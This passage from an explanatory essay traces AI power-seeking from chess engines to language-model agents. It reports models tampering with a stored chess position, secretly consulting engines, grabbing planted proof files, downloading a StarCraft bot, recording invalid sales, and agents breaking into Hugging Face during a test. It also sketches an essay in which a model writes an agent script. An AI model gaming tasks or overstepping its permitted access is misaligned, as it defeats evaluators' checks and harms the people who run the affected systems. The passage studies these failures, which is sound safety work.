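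Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seeking control over humanity, and that Turner and colleagues say little about how an agent would get from one to the other.

Thorstad's most interesting objection replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. In the doorway example, suppose Dreamland has four states in which the robot counts sheep. There are now six possible final states, four in Dreamland and two in the room, so Dreamland is best for two thirds of the rearrangements. Its power is 4/5, compared with 2/3 for the room. The same theorem now predicts that most robots will choose Dreamland over the room.

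Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then designers have an easy remedy for robots that resist being switched off. Or they could say that an intelligent robot would see that the four dreams are nearly the same and value them almost equally. That seems right, but then the answer depends on which differences the robot cares about, and we can't learn that by counting states. The original graph may also have exaggerated the case for staying on, if the robot doesn't much care where it stands.

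Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If a robot gives "off" the highest reward, it will switch itself off, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would keep it on. The theorem helps predict behaviour only if training is about as likely to produce one arrangement as another. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

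Tarsney doubts that the thesis will predict much because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. In chess, for example, a player may be able to trade a queen for two rooks. The queen and the rooks make different plans possible, so there may be no answer to which gives more power. It is easier to compare being switched off with staying on, or having one legal move with having forty.

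### From squares to the world

A program is under pressure to keep its options open whenever it has not yet determined which outcome will be best and will be able to choose later. This does not require consciousness, a will to survive or even a good evaluation function. The random chess program, AlphaZero and the robot in the doorway all meet these conditions, so there is no reason to expect the pressure to be limited to chess.

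The effect of seeking more options depends on what the options are. A chess engine that does this moves its knights to the centre, opens lines for its bishops and trades a blocked piece for an active one. It will also give up mobility when its search finds a checkmate. Its options are all legal chess moves, and having more of them gives it no control over a computer or a person.

Restricting the opponent is less likely to carry over. Shannon's formula rewards taking moves away from Black because one side's win is the other side's loss. Most dealings with people are not like that, and Gallow sees no reason to assume that an AI's power must come at humanity's expense. But if a program's goal conflicted with what people wanted, and its model included what they could do to stop it, there would be the same pressure to restrict them.

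## What happens when an open-ended agent is given the same problem?

In early 2025, researchers told several language models to win a game of chess and gave them access to the computer running it. Stockfish also searches for a way to win, but it can only consider legal moves. The language models were open-ended agents because they could also run commands and change files, and some of them tried to win by means other than playing better chess.

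### Seven models against Stockfish

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, set seven models against Stockfish, which was far too strong for any of them. Its researchers suspected that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems would pursue a goal more relentlessly than earlier models. Each model could write down its thoughts before moving, and the researchers read them. According to The Decoder, the main line of the prompt was "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine".

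According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its trials, and DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers hinted at it. The other three models, o1, o3-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview, did not try without a hint. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of its trials. In one losing game it wrote that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position in its favour, and Stockfish resigned.

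BGR reports that the reasoning models were more likely to cheat when they thought they might be losing. Judging by TIME's figures, o1-preview's tampering worked about one time in six.

A program that ranked its options only by the chance of winning would also have chosen to tamper, since it would almost certainly have lost an honest game against Stockfish. Stockfish chooses in a similar way, but it compares only chess moves. To consider tampering, o1-preview had to know that a file stored the position and that its opponent would resign if that position was hopeless. The evolved noughts-and-crosses player that crashed its rivals had no such knowledge and found its trick by trial and error.

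The percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that AI companies change their models without announcing it, so a later test might give different results. Early trials of o1-preview showed more tampering, but the rate then dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, and the researchers left the early trials out. Heavy demand for R1 during the study also limited its thinking time.

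### What did "win" mean?

Palisade later repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and found a larger effect. By then, critics were arguing about the prompt. The researchers themselves thought the word "powerful" in it might have been enough to set off the tampering.

One critic pointed out in an online discussion that the instructions told the models to look around the computer before playing, but didn't mention a tournament or say that the aim was to measure chess skill. A programmer might edit a game file for ordinary reasons, such as checking how Stockfish behaves when it is losing. The critic imagined someone locked in a room whose door opens when they beat a strong chess engine. If that person changed the game file and walked out, it would be unfair to tell everyone that they cheat at chess.

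A Palisade employee answered that the rules of chess are well known and that most of the models followed them when given the same instructions. Defenders of the experiment added that o3 still tampered when the prompt left out "powerful" or the instruction to look around. Another participant expected people to give agents equally careless instructions and command-line access in real life.

I think the critic is right that the original prompt is weak evidence about whether these models would break a rule they understood. But the dispute shows how they differ from a chess engine. Nobody has to tell Stockfish which kind of winning they mean, because its code defines a win and its search can't reach one any other way.

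The wording of the prompt still mattered a great deal in 2026. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reran a test from Goodhart Labs in which an agent plays Stockfish, without being told its opponent's name, on a computer where it can also reach a chess engine. The original prompt said that the test measured the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to say that the test measured chess ability "with other players". Each figure below comes from 20 games.

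| Agent | Consulted the engine, original prompt | Consulted the engine, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

The opponent was Stockfish both times, so the new sentence didn't make winning any easier. Phan and colleagues think the original set an obviously impossible task and left the agents unsure what people expected of them.

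A smaller trial supports the same conclusion. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* reports that GPT-6 Astra used its opponent's engine in 3 of 10 games, and in none of 10 games when the prompt included a 95-word agreement about honesty that didn't mention engines. All ten agents with the agreement lost. Even if the agreement had made no difference, all three cases would have fallen in the games without it about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence.

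Phan and colleagues also built their own benchmark, with ten kinds of task that offer a chance to cheat. In the board games, an agent has to win at chess or Go from a favourable position, and a configuration file reveals how to reach the opponent's engine. Grok 4.7 tried to cheat in every game and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't cheat there either, but its average cheating rate over all ten kinds of task was 75 per cent. A reminder to "submit your own work" cut GPT-6 Astra's average rate from 47 to 4 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75 to 80.

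### Changing the list of actions

*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models through a program that accepts only three actions: show the board, list the legal moves, and make a move. A model playing this way may have information about computer files, but it can't change them. Like a chess engine, it can't act outside the game, whatever its knowledge or goals.

A language model can also use a chess engine with permission. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a model that consults Lc0, the Leela project's engine, through six commands. It can ask for the engine's analysis, make and take back moves, and reset the board.

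| Setting | What the language model can do | How it could win without finding better moves itself |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM CHESS* | Look at the board and make legal moves | It couldn't |
| Language model with Lc0 | Also ask the engine for analysis | By following the engine, as its instructions allow |
| *CheatBench* board games | Run commands and reach the opponent's engine | By following the engine, against what people expect |
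| Palisade's experiment | Run commands on the computer that holds the game | By changing the game |

In the second and third settings, the engine does the same kind of search and is equally harmless. Whether using it is cheating depends on the agreement between the agent and the people who set the task, and the engine has no information about that agreement.

Similar behaviour appears in much simpler games. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) gave language models a game of noughts and crosses against an opponent that plays perfectly. Some altered the saved game, and a few altered the rules or the opponent. When the prompt stressed not losing, models often quit before they could lose.

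It is less clear whether agents do this more when they think for longer. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call the chess experiment a toy example and test eight other settings. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In four pairs of open models, the version taught to reason by reinforcement learning exploited such loopholes 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version without that training.

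Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models in the study exploited loopholes more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited loopholes at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting. A model's written reasoning is probably the closest thing it has to a visible search over plans, but the length of that reasoning does not reliably predict whether the model will break the rules.

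### Would a person just fetch Stockfish?

Before any of these experiments, people on an AI safety forum were arguing about whether hard tasks require dangerous plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* started the exchange with a paraphrased dialogue between its author and John Wentworth. They imagine asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer.

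Wentworth argues that an oracle can be dangerous even if it wants nothing and never acts, because the danger comes from the difficulty of the search. Suppose someone listed every possible plan in order of how likely it was to work. For a task as hard as curing cancer, Wentworth expects most of the plans near the top to involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of doing that to be bad for people. Human values are complicated, so it takes a lot of information to pick out the plans that respect them. If it took 20 bits, only about one workable plan in a million would be acceptable.

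Richard Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". The argument keeps the same structure, but chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo made the same substitution with other tasks, including proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He accepted that the argument might work for taking over the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should be more like that than like winning at chess.

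One participant suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is both easy and isolated. The participant thought a safe system could probably also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time, because the problem is tricky but isolated. Ngo asked why the line between safe and unsafe tasks should fall at any particular level of difficulty, and nobody could say exactly where it was.

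Another participant thought that chess programs behave as intended because people can describe their whole search space and keep them inside it. A person given the same task "would buy a copy of Stockfish" instead of studying chess. For a harder task, such as beating AlphaZero, the person would start gathering resources, and a general AI might do the same. Someone else imagined an oracle that aimed to make a win as certain as possible. It would tell its user to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The question would hint that the user knew about an affair, and the grandmaster would throw the game.

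Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system would do undesirable things when given almost any task, so he thought its behaviour was little evidence about whether a particular task *requires* such a system. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do each task would have to be, and hoped that some very valuable tasks would need little agency. Chess is an encouraging example because it is hard for people, yet programmers found it easy to specify a search for good moves.

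Later events support both sides. Models that were not superintelligent have looked for help outside the game. In Palisade's experiment, as Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser*, some models used Stockfish itself to help them play against Stockfish. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reported that, during a tournament for the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War, the model had downloaded and run a leading bot written by people. Lane (2026) covers the same case in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*.

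Chess and StarCraft don't require such behaviour, as the copied programs show. So Ngo's point about tasks stands, but it is less reassuring when people give every task to the same general agent. For example, in one of Phan and colleagues' tests, agents worked on a famous unsolved mathematics problem. The problem had no connection to the real world, but the agents could act outside it, and the researchers had planted a file that supposedly contained a proof. Each of the nine agents tried to open the file in more than half of its runs.

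Ngo's hope therefore depends partly on whether anyone writes a specialised search. Shannon could outline one for chess in a short paper because the rules supply an exact transition model. Nobody has such a model for curing cancer, so a general agent may be the only system available.

### Harmless parts that add up to an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model that isn't an agent at all. It predicts text, remembers nothing between uses, and can think for the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a script of a few lines that does the following:

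1. It asks the model for a list of ideas.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code to carry it out.
3. It runs the code.

The script is a small, crude agent. It has a goal and acts, but it hardly searches, because it tries every idea without scoring any. The model could write it without wanting to become an agent, because it only had to recognise that such scripts exist and that this one might work.

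The user in the story reads the script and doesn't run it. According to the essay, the script might simply have crashed or placed some unwanted orders if the user had run it. But the essay also describes how one copy of the model might notice that the copies were badly coordinated, add shared records, and start improving the whole system. This is the least convincing part, since errors would accumulate at each step and the model would have to correct them all. The earlier part is realistic, because today's coding agents are, roughly, language models that other software calls in a loop, with permission to run what they write.

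According to the essay, the danger comes from how good the answers are. A system that is very good at general tasks will find powerful plans, and handing the work to an agent is often an effective plan. If the user forbids the model to call itself, its plan is to call a different model. Search happens only during training, when it shapes the model and can't yet hurt anyone. If this is right, whether a program searches is the wrong test for danger.

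The example also weakens the idea that small, readable output keeps a program safe. The script is a few lines long and the user can understand it, but its effects depend on code that the model hasn't written yet. A chess move can't start another program. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed a person who attaches a "master" program to a question-answering system, whereas here the system proposes the master program as its answer.

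In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gave an economic reason to expect the same outcome. A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than a system that acts by itself, so competition favours the agent. Agents may also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

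This pressure has had little effect on chess engines and SAT solvers, which have remained tools for decades. A SAT solver would gain nothing from being able to act, because its formulas don't refer to anything it could act on. Instead, people have started to build agents that use such programs, or to have agents write them.

### SAT solvers that AI agents write

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) presents SATLUTION, a system in which AI coding agents improve SAT solvers. The agents work on a solver's entire code, including its search rules, algorithms and settings, whereas an earlier system, AlphaEvolve, refined single files. They run each version and use the measured times to decide what to change next.

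The measure is the PAR-2 score, the average time per problem, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. If the limit is 5,000 seconds, a solver that takes 100 seconds on one formula, 400 on another, and fails on a third scores (100 + 400 + 10,000) / 3 = 3,500 seconds. On the 2025 SAT Competition problems, SATLUTION's solvers had a better (lower) score than the competition's two best entries.

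The resulting solver is as narrow as one written by people, and it doesn't represent the agents that wrote it.

The process that produces the solver is much less narrow. Older tuning programs choose only among a solver's settings, but SATLUTION's agents choose among programs, which can do anything their computer permits. The safety of the process depends on the limits on that computer, the tests, and any people who read the code.

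Checking the answers doesn't catch everything either. An agent could write a solver that recognised the test formulas and printed stored answers to them. Every answer would be correct, but the solver would be useless on new problems. Real agents have taken similar shortcuts in other programming work. In 68 per cent of Phan and colleagues' software tasks, which ask for a repair to existing code, one agent looked for the known fix in the project's history. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.
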